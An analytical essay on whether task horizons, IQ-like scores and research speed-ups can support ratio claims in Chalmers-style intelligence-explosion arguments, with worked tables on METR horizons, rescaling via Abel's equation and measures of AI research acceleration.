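If the model's horizon doubles from one hour to two, its failure rate halves, from 0.69 to 0.35 per hour, and its success rate on one-hour tasks rises from 50% to 71%. The size of the improvement therefore depends on which of these measures is used.

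If the model were exactly right, hours would have a better claim to be the natural unit, because task lengths would add up as Michell requires of a quantity. A system with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task would have a 25% chance of completing two in a row, the same as its chance of completing one two-hour task.

METR counts solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, rather than as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could do the work in parallel. A real multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a problem that only makes sense to someone who remembers the previous ones.

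Ord's formula also makes the testable prediction that the 80% horizon should always be 32% of the 50% horizon, because 2^(−0.32) is 0.8.

| Case | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 32% |
| Models in Kwa and colleagues' paper | 17–25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, original suite | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, larger suite | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 17% |
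| Claude Opus 4.6, counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | over 22% |

The measured shares are all lower, so success falls more slowly with task length than the formula predicts. METR's curve for Opus 4.5 gives a 71.5% chance of success on a one-hour task. If a two-hour task were like two independent one-hour tasks that must both succeed, the chance of success would be 51%, but the curve gives 63%.

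The last two rows show that METR's method accounts for part of the gap. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and a few such failures make the fitted curve much flatter, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. Errors in the task lengths have a similar effect for the best models. METR estimates that only 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of the true length.

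The rest of the gap may arise because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty for a model. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A constant failure rate would give it a roughly even chance of success on each of these tasks. If some tasks are easy for a model and others nearly impossible, its average success rate falls slowly with length, because the easy tasks remain easy when they are long.

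METR also tried the Weibull survival curve, a more flexible formula in which the failure rate can rise or fall during a task. It predicted results left out of the fitting about as well as METR's usual curve. A falling failure rate would match the low shares in the table, but so would a mixture of easy and hard tasks, and the overall success rates are not enough to distinguish between the two.

### What an infinite horizon would mean

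In his 2026 paper on intelligence explosions, Ord compares METR's horizon to the mean time between failures, an engineering measure of how long a machine runs on average before it fails. This measure becomes infinite when the failure rate reaches zero, even if the rate has been falling steadily.

As an illustration, suppose a model's failure rate falls by 0.1 per hour each year.

| Year | Failures per hour | 50% horizon | Growth in horizon over the year | Success on one-hour tasks |
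|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 1.7 hours | – | 67% |
| 1 | 0.3 | 2.3 hours | 33% | 74% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 3.5 hours | 50% | 82% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 6.9 hours | 100% | 90% |
| 4 | 0 | infinite | infinite | 100% |

The horizon exceeds every finite value before the end of year 4, so its growth is singular. But the failure rate falls by the same amount each year, and success on one-hour tasks only rises to 100%.

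Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics for a value that becomes infinite only because of how someone chose to measure. In Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 mathematical description of a black hole, some quantities became infinite at the outer boundary, the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that nothing infinite happens there and that different coordinates remove these infinities, though the singularity at the centre remains in any coordinates.

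According to Ord, an infinite METR horizon would mean only that a system completes benchmark-type tasks of any length with perfect reliability. Such a system might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples. Other systems could be much more capable even at the same kinds of work, solving harder problems with less computing power.

An infinite 50% horizon can require even less than Ord suggests. In both formulas above it implies perfect reliability, because any less reliable system's success rate falls towards zero as tasks get longer. But a system that succeeds on 60% of tasks at every length also has an infinite 50% horizon, because its success rate never drops to 50%, and it has no 80% horizon. Kwa and colleagues make a similar point about artificial general intelligence (AGI). If an AGI has at least a 50% chance of completing each task that human experts can, its 50%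 horizon is infinite by definition. They add that this would not make it arbitrarily capable. An infinite horizon is therefore compatible with roughly human-level intelligence, far short of AI++.

### Forecasts of faster-than-exponential growth

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, expects horizons to grow faster than exponentially, partly because of the definition of AGI just described. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so if AGI arrives and its horizon is infinite, growth must become faster than exponential at some point before then.

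The group also argues that later doublings should require fewer new skills. Going from one-day to two-day projects may require better planning and the ability to recover from more kinds of mistakes, but someone who can manage a one-year project has most of the skills for a two-year one. In the group's model, each doubling can therefore be easier than the last.

Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon doubles 20 times in about 35 months and becomes infinite after 40 months. If each doubling takes only 5% less time, the horizon becomes infinite after 80 months. If every doubling takes four months, it never becomes infinite. METR considers the argument from AGI a good one but notes that the forecasts depend strongly on this assumption about doubling times, for which there is little data. Changing it can move the group's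 date for an AI system that automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

The historical evidence on whether task horizons grow faster than exponentially is mixed. Kwa and colleagues found that an exponential fitted the horizons from 2019 to early 2025 very well, while a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, fitted poorly. The doubling time has since shortened. But training models to carry out long sequences of actions may have given horizons a one-time boost, and METR's change of task suite alone shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days.

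Even if the forecast is right, ability may not be accelerating. The argument from AGI applies however slowly AGI arrives, because it depends on the horizon becoming infinite at a level that a human expert could match. In the table above, the horizon grows faster than exponentially while the failure rate falls at a steady pace.

The argument from skills also implies that equal ratios of horizon are not equal gains in ability. If moving from one-year to two-year projects takes fewer new skills than moving from one-day to two-day projects, the later doubling is a smaller gain in skill. Progress measured in new skills could therefore be steady or slowing while the horizon accelerates. For example, each AI system in a series could have twice the horizon of the one before, satisfying the ratio reading of the proportionality thesis on the scale of hours, while acquiring fewer new skills than the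 previous system did.

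## Chalmers's argument from self-amplifying capacities

IQ, capability indices, computing power and task horizons do not establish how much more intelligent one system is than another. Chalmers expected doubts about measuring intelligence, and in 2010 he also gave a version of his argument that doesn't require defining it. This version replaces intelligence with any capacity that helps a system create others with more of the same capacity, such as the ability to write programs. But it still relies on comparing ratios, so it needs a scale for that capacity.

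### Why Chalmers drops intelligence

Many researchers accept that people have a general intelligence, often written g, which correlates with many separate abilities. Others reject it, and Chalmers wanted an argument that they could accept too. They think there are many ways to evaluate a thinking system, and none deserves the name "intelligence" more than the rest. Even a notion that works well for humans may not extend to machines. The correlations might also not hold in machines, so a machine could score high on one kind of problem but do badly on others that a person with the same score would find easy.

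The philosopher Ned Block made a similar suggestion in his comments on Chalmers's argument. According to *The Singularity, Again*, he thought human intelligence might be a disparate "bag of tricks" that won't explode. This would be a serious problem for an argument about intelligence as a whole, but less so for one about a single capacity, because one of the tricks could be the ability to build better machines.

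### Ranking minds on one line

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that minds cannot all be placed on a single line from less to more intelligent. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Measuring this as one number would require dividing all possible tasks into types, weighting each type, testing the system on every type and combining the results. If one way of doing this gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, they say, there will always be another that is about as plausible and gives a very different figure.

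Different weights can change the order in which systems rank as well as their scores. Suppose system A scores 90 for programming and 40 for interpreting images, while system B scores 60 and 80. With equal weights, B is ahead by 70 to 65. If programming counts double, A is ahead by 73 to 67. This is a deeper problem than a missing unit or zero, because even an ordinal scale needs a settled order. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that a curve of exponentially growing intelligence requires such an order, since without one there is nothing to put on the vertical axis.

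The choice of weights matters less among humans if people who do well on one kind of task tend to do well on others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be "strange intelligence", superhuman at some tasks and worse than people at others, sometimes within the same field. If they are right, we can infer little about a machine's other abilities from a high score on an IQ test. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes a similar view, on which machines can exceed humans on some dimensions while remaining different on others. It adds that even a radically non-human system can be compared with people on one dimension at a time, such as planning or scientific ability, which is close to what Chalmers proposes.

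The objection does not apply to every ranking, because a system that does better on every type of task ranks higher however the tasks are weighted. Good's ultraintelligent machine meets this condition, since he defined it as one that far surpasses people in all intellectual activities. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that such a machine will appear, because they think people will probably keep some advantages as long as AI systems have a different architecture from ours.

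In *The mystery of David Chalmers*, Dennett (2012) praised the original paper for its clarity and fairness. By Chalmers's account, Dennett's only concrete objection was to human-centred measures of intelligence, and it concerned who draws up the scale. Chalmers replied that such a measure would still capture something people care about, and that the argument may also work with a less human-centred measure that humans did not devise. He added that Dennett had given no reason to deny any of the argument's premises.

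The first reply works better for the new version of the argument than for the old one. The new version separates the capacity that drives the process from the capacities people care about, so the driving capacity can be completely alien. The second reply leaves more to prove, because a measure that nobody devised would still have to support the ratios the argument depends on.

### The formal argument

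Chalmers uses two capacities. G, the self-amplifying capacity, drives the process, and H is a correlated capacity that people care about. He then defines his terms as follows:

- A *parameter* assigns a positive real number to every cognitive system. It *measures* a capacity if one system gets a higher number than another exactly when it has more of the capacity.
- G′(x) is the highest value of G among the systems that x could create. It is design ability as defined earlier, with G in place of intelligence.
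- G *strictly tracks* H if, whenever system a has a higher G than system b, H(a)/H(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b). A 10% lead in G must bring a lead of at least 10% in H.
- G *loosely tracks* H if, for every value y, there is a value x such that all systems with G above x have H above y. Some systems with G above x must also exist, so that the condition isn't empty.
- A system is *downstream* from x if a sequence of creators with ever-higher G leads from x to it.
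- G is *self-amplifying* relative to x if x can create a system with a higher G than its own, and G strictly tracks G′ in systems downstream from x.

The argument then has two premises:

(i) G is self-amplifying relative to us.

(ii) G loosely tracks H downstream from us.

The conclusion is that, absent defeaters, there will be systems whose G and H far exceed human levels.

The proof starts with AI₀, which is us. By premise (i), we can create an AI₁ with a higher G. Let δ be the ratio G(AI₁)/G(AI₀), which is greater than 1. Strict tracking says that AI₁ must be ahead of us in design ability by at least the same ratio, so

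G′(AI₁) ≥ δ × G′(AI₀)

We were able to create AI₁, so G′(AI₀) is at least G(AI₁). AI₁ can therefore create an AI₂ with G(AI₂) ≥ δ × G(AI₁). The same step applies to AI₂ and every later system, and after n generations G has risen by a factor of at least δⁿ, which exceeds any number if n is large enough. Premise (ii) then takes H past any value too. (The first step compares AI₁ with AI₀, so we have to count as members of our own line.)

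Dividing G′ by G gives the factor by which the best system that a system can design exceeds its designer. G strictly tracks G′ exactly when this factor never falls as G rises. If people can create a system with 1.1 times their own G, strict tracking requires every later system in the line to be able to create one with at least 1.1 times its own G.

Chalmers weakens the premises in several ways. They need to hold only for one type of system, perhaps systems with a certain architecture, provided that each can create a successor of the same type. G and H can also amplify each other. The growth also does not have to continue forever. If systems far above human level in H require a thousandfold increase in G, and each generation increases G by 10%, 73 generations are enough.

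### Programming ability and reasoning ability

In Chalmers's example, G is a measure of programming ability and H is some specific reasoning ability. He finds it "not unreasonable" that people can create systems that program better than they do, and that those systems can create even better programmers. He also expects programming ability to correlate with various reasoning abilities. He concludes that, if so, we should expect those reasoning abilities to explode, absent defeaters.

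The example supports a weaker claim than premise (i). Suppose that people score 100 for programming, the best programmer they can create scores 110, and the best that this system can create scores 115.5. Better programmers create better programmers, as Chalmers describes, but the improvement factor falls from 1.10 to 1.05, so strict tracking fails. His reasons for finding the example plausible concern only which system is better, but the proof depends on the ratio between their scores.

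Chalmers acknowledges that the link with H is also open to doubt. Programming ability might explode without a similar rise in the ability to solve scientific or social problems, wage war or make peace. He calls this a correlation obstacle. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's account of strange intelligence makes the obstacle more serious, since a line of machines selected for programming might write extraordinary programs but have poor judgement about everything else.

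Chalmers's partial answer is that the systems in the line need not have H themselves, as long as they become better at creating systems that have it. For example, design ability probably does not correlate with happiness, but it may well correlate with the ability to create happy systems. H could then rise in a line of offshoots, if the designers chose to make them. This makes more capacities relevant, but it adds another condition about what the designers want.

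The freedom to choose G also has a drawback. Thorstad holds that any singularity hypothesis specifies the quantity that will grow, and he picks intelligence. Chalmers's argument doesn't specify the quantity, so anyone who uses it to predict an explosion has to say what G is and give a reason to think that its improvement factor doesn't fall, which requires numbers for G.

### Strict tracking under rescaling

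Suppose each system can create one exactly 10% better than itself, as in the four-machine example. A designer that scores 110 can create a system that scores 121, and a designer that scores 121 can create one that scores 133.1. The ratio between the two designers' scores is 1.1, and so is the ratio between their designs' scores, so strict tracking holds exactly. The table shows the same test on other scales that keep the systems in the same order.

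| Scale | Ratio of the two designers | Ratio of their best designs | Strict tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 1.1000 | 1.1000 | Holds |
| Square of the score | 1.2100 | 1.2100 | Holds |
| Square root of the score | 1.0488 | 1.0488 | Holds |
| Logarithm of the score | 1.0203 | 1.0199 | Fails |
| Score plus 100 | 1.0524 | 1.0548 | Holds |
| Score minus 50 | 1.1833 | 1.1704 | Fails |
| exp(score/10) | 3.00 | 3.35 | Holds |

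Raising every score to the same positive power never changes the result, because it raises both sides of the inequality to that power and the larger side stays larger. Multiplying every score by a constant has no effect either, because the constant cancels out.

This makes the formal condition more robust than talk of "10% more". For example, whether strict tracking holds does not depend on whether a chess federation rates single games or matches won by a two-game lead, although switching from games to matches turns a 10% advantage in strength into 21%. In Elo points, strict tracking requires a program's best design to lead the program by at least as many points as in earlier generations. If programs are rated on strength at chess, the condition therefore needs only an interval scale of Elo, although it looks like a claim about ratios.

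Taking logarithms or moving the zero is different, because either can turn success into failure. Moving the zero can also turn failure into success. Suppose four successive best designs score 100, 110, 120.5 and 131.525. The improvement factor falls from 1.100 to 1.095 and then 1.091, so strict tracking fails. If the examiners add 100 points to every score, the scores become 200, 210, 220.5 and 231.525, and each system after the first scores exactly 5% higher than its creator.

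Growth can continue even when the test fails. On a logarithmic scale, a steady 10% gain raises the scores by equal steps, and they still pass every finite number. The choice of scale does change how soon the line of systems seems to reach a distant goal. If "far above human level" means 100 times the starting score of 100, the line reaches it in 49 generations. If it means a logarithmic score 100 times the natural logarithm of 100, the line reaches it in 4,784.

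Under Chalmers's definition, a parameter measures a capacity if it puts systems in the right order. Every scale in the table does this, so the definition does not determine which one to use. He adds in parentheses that one might also require degrees of the parameter G to "correspond to degrees of C in some formal or intuitive sense", where C is the capacity. The whole dispute about scale depends on this optional requirement.

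A formal sense would be something like the way lengths add when two rods are laid end to end. An equivalent for programming ability is hard to find. Two equally good programmers can finish twice as many separate jobs in a day as one, but they may be unable to write a program that was too difficult for either alone, so doubling their output is no reason to call the pair twice as able. The speed at which systems do research has a true zero and is a possible G, though it is closer to a measure of output than of ability.

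Chalmers already used the intuitive sense as his standard for intelligence when he confined the argument to measures that agree well enough with intuition. Intuition can reject some odd scales, and would probably reject one on which the scores keep doubling while the machines hardly change. But people can notice that the machines hardly change only by looking at what the machines can do, which is a question about H.

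### Making every gain proportionate

If an intelligence scale only has to put systems in the right order, changing the scale can make premise (i) true in almost any case where each system can improve on itself. The proof uses Abel's equation.

Let f(g) be the highest score that a system with score g can give to a design of its own. Suppose that f rises continuously with g, so that slightly better designers can create slightly better systems, and that f(g) is always greater than g. Abel's equation asks for a function α (alpha) such that

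α(f(g)) = α(g) + 1

On the scale α, every system can create a successor exactly one point above itself. Raising 1.1 to the power of α gives a scale on which every successor is 10% better than its creator, so strict tracking holds.

Such a scale is easy to construct. Suppose the first system scores 100 and its best design scores 110. The examiners keep all scores from 100 to 110 and rescore the best design of each system in this range at 1.1 times its creator's score. A system that scores 105 keeps its score, and its best design gets 115.5, whatever that design scored before. This fills the new scale from 110 to 121. The examiners then apply the same rule to designers in that range, and so on. The order of the systems never changes because better designers have better best designs, and the pieces of the scale join up because f has no jumps.

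The procedure eventually reaches every score that a system in the line can have. If it did not, the successive scores would approach some level within the range without passing it. By continuity, a system at that level could not create anything better than itself, which contradicts the assumption that f(g) is always greater than g.

The 10% figure is as arbitrary as the rest of the construction. If the examiners had used a factor of 2, every generation would be twice as good as the last. For a finite series of machines, they don't need an equation, because they can number the machines 100, 110, 121 and 133.1 from worst to best.

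Premise (i) could still be false on every scale that preserves the order. A better programmer might be a worse designer of programmers, so that G′ falls where G rises. Or the line might reach a system that cannot create anything better than itself.

### Improvement below a ceiling

The construction works even when the improvements shrink towards zero. In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, the gains halve from 10% to 5%, 2.5% and so on, so a line of machines that starts at 100 never passes about 121.4. The table shows the scores of the same machines after the examiners have rescaled them.

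| Generation | Original score | Gain in per cent | New score | Gain in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.00 | – | 100.0 | – |
| 1 | 110.00 | 10 | 110.0 | 10 |
| 2 | 115.50 | 5 | 121.0 | 10 |
| 3 | 118.39 | 2.5 | 133.1 | 10 |
| 4 | 119.87 | 1.25 | 146.4 | 10 |
| 10 | 121.35 | 0.02 | 259.4 | 10 |
| 49 | 121.37 | almost 0 | 10,672 | 10 |

The 49th successor has more than 100 times the first system's capacity on the new scale, where growth never ends, but 21% more on the old scale, where improvement has almost stopped by then. Both scales put the machines in the same order, so both measure the capacity on Chalmers's definition. He might reasonably answer that the new scale exaggerates tiny differences, but he would then have to insist on the requirement about degrees, which he left optional.

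His definition limits the rescaling, because a parameter has to cover all cognitive systems. If some possible system lies above the old ceiling, the new scale has no finite number left for it, since systems in the line below already have arbitrarily high numbers. Premise (i) is then false on every scale that covers that system. If nothing above the ceiling is possible, or if the scale only has to cover systems downstream from us, the rescaling succeeds. Premise (i) is therefore very strong if the scale has to include all possible systems, because it then implies that the line eventually surpasses every one of them in G. If the scale only has to include the line itself, the premise is very weak and implies little more than that each system can design a better one.

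On the second reading, the argument depends almost entirely on premise (ii). Suppose the first system can solve 20 problems on a list of 100, and a system at the old ceiling would solve 30. No system in the line will ever solve more than 30, even though the rescaled G grows without limit. So G does not loosely track the number of problems solved, and premise (ii) is false. Chalmers lists diminishing returns among the structural obstacles, which threaten premise (i). The rescaling turns them into a correlation obstacle, since G now grows as required but nothing of interest grows with it.

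Premise (ii) is also more demanding than Chalmers's informal explanation suggests. He explains that loose tracking requires only that a large enough increase in G can always produce some small increase in H, but his formal definition requires H to pass every value. If H equals 200 − 10,000/G, then H is 100 when G is 100, 190 when G is 1,000 and 199 when G is 10,000. Every increase in G raises H a little, but H never passes 200. The informal explanation rules this out only if the small increases have a fixed minimum size, and setting that minimum requires a scale for H.

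Changing the scale of G doesn't affect premise (ii), because any threshold on the old scale has an equivalent on the new one. The scale of H does matter, because the examiners could stretch H near 200 as they stretched G near 121.4, and H would then pass every number as well. Describing H by what a system can do, such as which problems it can solve, instead of by a score prevents this. But once G is measured only by position in the line, the claim that a high enough G brings every ability on the list amounts to the claim that the line will reach those abilities, which is the conclusion the argument was supposed to establish.

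The parody about superteachers, which Chalmers heard from an audience member at Berkeley, shows why this matters. Chalmers suspects that the brain's limited capacity would lead to diminishing returns. But if each teacher can still train one who is very slightly better, there is some scale on which teaching ability rises by 10% with every generation, forever, even though pupils' brains remain as limited as before.

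### McDermott's convergence objection

McDermott objected that a series of ever-smaller increases will reach a limit. Chalmers answered that the definition of δ excludes such a series. The formal version with G also excludes it, because the improvement factor would fall.

Chalmers's reply is logically correct. McDermott's series is a counterexample to a claim Chalmers never made, that endless improvement always leads far from the starting point. But excluding a series of scores does not exclude the machines that received those scores. The machines in the last table meet the definition on the new scale but not on the original one, so whether the reply excludes them depends on which scale Chalmers is using. Specifying δ does not settle which scale that is, because δ is itself a number on the scale.

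McDermott also argued that the key premise relies on extendible methods, meaning methods of creating AI that people can easily improve, and that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that his argument uses such methods only for the short step from human-level AI to AI+, where a small extension is enough. After that, he expects more intelligent systems to keep finding new methods. He also distinguishes climbing a hill by gradual improvements, which can end at a local peak, from "hill-leaping", in which a designer sees a better region some distance away and goes straight there.

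This part of the exchange is about the machines themselves, so changing the scale does not affect it. Leaping would get a line of systems past a local peak if the systems below the peak can make the leap. If only a system at the peak or beyond could find the better region, the line would approach the peak forever without getting past it. Chalmers also thinks it would be extremely surprising if evolution had come close to exhausting what computation allows. That is good evidence that much better systems are possible, but weaker evidence that each system in the line can design the next one.

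Chalmers also has a fallback in case human algorithms are already close to the best possible. Faster and more numerous systems might still produce something close to AI++. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years, and places it at least as far above us as we are above dogs. The comparison is clear about time, since five years is about 158 million seconds. But the original argument treats speed as separate from intelligence, so this being would have effects close to those of AI++ but would not be a step in the series the argument describes.

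### What follows from order alone

Chalmers's premises still support a weaker argument without an agreed scale. If people can create a system that programs better than they do, and every system in the line can create one that programs better still, then absent defeaters there will be an endless series of ever-better programmers, starting above human level. This gives the equivalent of AI+ for programming but not AI++, since the series might stay below a ceiling just above human level.

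The argument can use a target instead of a multiple of human ability. Let Z be a possible system whose abilities everyone would accept as superintelligent. Suppose that the ability of the best system a designer can create rises continuously with the designer's own ability, and that a system at any level up to and including Z's could create one better than itself. If each system creates the best successor it can, the successors will surpass Z after a finite number of generations. Otherwise, their abilities would approach a limit no higher than Z's level, and a system at exactly that limit could not create a better one, which contradicts the second assumption.

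This argument uses no ratios, differences or zero, so it holds on every scale that preserves the order. The line with the ceiling at 121.4 does not contradict it, because a system at exactly 121.4 could create nothing better. A critic should challenge the second assumption, which covers levels that no existing system has reached, including any level that the line would only approach. A long record of successful improvements below a ceiling would not show that there is no ceiling.

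The target also has to be a system with particular abilities. If Z is defined only as "100 times better at programming than people", the argument needs a scale again. If Z is a better programmer than any system so far but has poor scientific judgement, passing Z would not produce what most people mean by superintelligence. So the argument still needs a modest form of premise (ii), which claims that systems beyond Z in programming have the other abilities that matter.

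*Rebooting the Singularity*, a post about a paper written with Tom Davidson of Forethought, also defends a weaker claim. The paper separates weak and strong versions of the singularity hypothesis, and argues that the weak one is nearly as worrying for AI safety and considerably easier to defend. But both versions concern a period of rapid progress, and order alone doesn't determine speed. The line might pass Z after ten generations or after ten billion. If each generation took a year, that would mean ten years or ten billion, whereas Chalmers expected AI++ within decades of AI+.

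## Measuring design ability by research speed

An argument that only ranks systems by intelligence does not establish how fast progress will be. Scoring a system by how much it adds to AI research can help. This contribution can serve as Chalmers's G, and it is measured in researchers or months rather than in units taken from a test. Forecasters have estimated how many researchers a system is equivalent to and compared its judgement with the range among human researchers. Developers also estimate how much sooner a team gets a result with the system's help.

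### Counting equal researchers

Ord describes the simplest version, in which AI systems can already do AI research as well as a person. The amount of AI labour L is then

L = C × A

where C is the computing power that a developer devotes to research and A is how efficiently the systems use it. If running the equivalent of one researcher takes 100 chips, a developer with a million chips has 10,000 researchers. If better algorithms cut the requirement to 50 chips, A has doubled and the same chips run 20,000.

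This is a ratio scale because zero means no researchers, and 10% more efficiency means 10% more researchers whether the developer counts single chips or racks of them. The percentage is meaningful because all the researchers are equally able, so each adds the same amount of labour.

For the same reason, nothing in the model becomes more intelligent. A line of successors could rise a thousandfold on this scale and consist of the same researcher in ever-larger numbers. Ord calls growth in A an efficiency explosion or, more precisely, a "labour explosion", rather than an intelligence explosion. He considers such a model something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also do research that makes them more intelligent, but he adds that a real intelligence explosion still has to be modelled.

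Research speed also does not rise in proportion to the number of researchers, because people working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts and have to coordinate. Economists call this the stepping-on-toes effect. If research speed grew as the square root of the number of researchers, doubling A would make research only 41% faster. Both quantities are measured on ratio scales, but a steady percentage gain in one can be a different percentage gain in the other.

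### Converting ability into workers

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* summarises a 2025 paper by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson about AI systems that could handle the whole development cycle, from formulating research questions to testing solutions. Better software would make such systems more capable and reduce the computing power needed to run them. Eth and Davidson measure both gains on one scale by treating greater capability as equivalent to more workers. If 1,000 copies of a new system get as much done as 3,000 copies of the old one, each new copy counts as three workers. If each new copy also needs half as much computing power, the developer gets six times the labour from the same chips.

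The conversion assumes that some number of old workers can match a new one. This is plausible for writing routine code, but much less so for having an idea that none of the old workers would ever have. If no number of old workers is enough, the new system counts as infinitely many of them, even though it may be only slightly better. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* also estimates the returns from efficiency improvements alone, which does not require the conversion.

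The exchange rate also depends on how well the old workers combine. Suppose a new system doubles a laboratory's research speed.

| How research speed grows with the number of workers | Old workers that one new worker is worth |
|---|---|
| In proportion | 2 |
| As the square root | 4 |
| As the number to the power of 0.3 | about 10 |

The new system is the same in all three rows. Moving from one row to another raises every ratio to some power, which doesn't affect strict tracking, as with chess matches and single games. But this holds only if the exponent stays the same as the workforce grows, and a project with a million workers may have far fewer tasks left to divide than one with a hundred.

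A system may also do as much as a hundred people at programming but only half as much as one person at deciding what to study. Combining these figures requires weights, which are less arbitrary than those in an intelligence test because a research project needs certain amounts of each kind of work. The weights still change as the research does, and once a system can produce code with almost no effort, further skill at coding becomes less valuable.

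### Research taste

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is a forecasting model that includes "research taste", roughly the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. The model expresses this ability through differences between human researchers. A researcher three standard deviations above the median has ideas about 3.7 times as good, so one who is d standard deviations above it has ideas better by a factor of

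3.7^(d/3)

Each additional standard deviation of design ability (d) multiplies the value of a researcher's ideas by about 1.55, so a fixed difference in d always corresponds to a fixed ratio in value. Elo ratings are related to chess strength in the same way.

The unit of d depends on how much human researchers differ from one another. If a company recruited only from the top tenth of the field, its researchers would differ less, and the same machine would be more standard deviations above the median. The factor of 3.7 has to come separately, from someone's judgement of how much more a laboratory gets from its best researchers than from its typical ones.

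The formula is an extrapolation beyond the best humans. Under it, a machine nine standard deviations above the median would have ideas 50 times as good as the median. On a normal curve, about one person in 9 × 10¹⁸ ranks that high, so nobody can check the figure against human researchers. A straight line through the same two points, the median and three standard deviations, gives 9.1 times instead of 50. A survey with only 12 respondents offers limited support for a constant factor per standard deviation within the human range. The model also puts a limit on taste, so taste eventually grows more slowly than an exponential.

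Researchers can also test a model's taste directly. Anthropic had AI models score research proposals and compared the preferences implied by their scores with those in a dataset called TASTE. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the dataset on 60% of pairs, against an estimated 77% for human researchers. It reached 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different prompts, possibly because models comparing answers to the same prompt pay too much attention to how well each answers it. Such a test can show that a model has worse judgement than people, but it is less useful for a model with better judgement than the dataset, which would lose marks wherever it disagreed.

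Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a different test, based on 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude took an unproductive detour. Various models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons and Claude Mythos Preview won 64%. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20%. Anthropic acknowledges that how the models compare with humans depends on which moments it picked, so the useful comparison is between models on the same set.

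### Timing a named result

The research speed-up is the time a team takes to reach a certain result without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. Suppose a team would need 12 months without AI to build a model that passes a given set of tests. With one AI system it needs 8 months, a speed-up of 1.5. With the next generation of AI, a project that would take 12 months without AI takes 6 months, a speed-up of 2.

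Neither figure requires a scale of intelligence. The team only has to time its work and recognise when it has matched or improved on the result, which requires ranking results from worse to better. Measuring the time in days instead of months makes no difference.

Research speed can still be counted either as the speed-up or as the "added speed", which is the speed-up minus 1. Added speed measures the AI's contribution as a multiple of the unaided team's pace. The table adds a third generation, with which a 12-month project takes 4.5 months.

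| Months with AI | Speed-up | Gain in per cent | Added speed | Gain in per cent | Months saved | Gain in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.50 | – | 0.50 | – | 4.0 | – |
| 6 | 2.00 | 33 | 1.00 | 100 | 6.0 | 50 |
| 4.5 | 2.67 | 33 | 1.67 | 67 | 7.5 | 25 |

Strict tracking holds if design ability is scored by the speed-up, but fails if it is scored by the added speed or the months saved. The speed-up describes the whole team, so it is 1 when the AI is useless. The added speed is 0 in that case, so it is arguably the better measure of what the AI itself adds. Using physical units does not determine which of these scores the proportionality thesis should use.

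The unaided time is the weak point in practice, because it has to be estimated for a project that nobody carried out without AI. If the team would have needed 10 months unaided rather than 12, the three speed-ups would be 1.25, 1.67 and 2.22. The gain between generations would still be 33%, because the error scales every figure equally. But a laboratory cannot discover the same thing three times, so each generation needs a different result and a new estimate, and the errors may not cancel. If the project in the second row would have taken 9 months without AI rather than 12, the speed-up was 1.5 and the second system was no better than the first.

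If people could never reach a result alone, the unaided time is infinite, and so is the speed-up. Researchers could avoid this by timing each system against its predecessor on the same problem, provided neither has had access to the other's answer. They could then multiply the speed-ups for successive pairs to get an overall figure, but only if one system's advantage over another is about the same on every problem.

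Research speed seldom rises in proportion to design ability, because the parts of research speed up by different amounts. Suppose a 12-month project consists of nine months of programming and three months of waiting for experiments to run. An AI system that programs ten times as fast reduces the total to 3.9 months, a speed-up of 3.1. A system that programs instantly reduces it to three months, a speed-up of 4, which is the most that better programming can achieve. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic says it has already encountered an example, because human review has become a bottleneck now that Claude writes so much code.

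Research speed also differs from Chalmers's measure of design ability, which sets no deadline. A system that works exactly as people do, only twice as fast, doubles the speed of research but can design only what people could eventually design themselves. Measuring design ability by the best system a designer could create within a year would give the faster designer credit for its speed. But the examiners would then be comparing two designs instead of two times, and they would again need a scale to say how much better one design is.

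### Measurements at Anthropic

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

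These figures measure the speed of a program, not of research. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and cautions against reading it as a real-world training speed-up. If the original code had been twice as fast and the models had finished with the same programs, the figures would have been 1.5 and 26. The ratio between them would still be about 17, so it is more informative than either figure. But the ratio comes from one task with a fixed goal and a limit on how fast the program can get, so it does not show that Mythos Preview is 17 times as good at designing AI systems.

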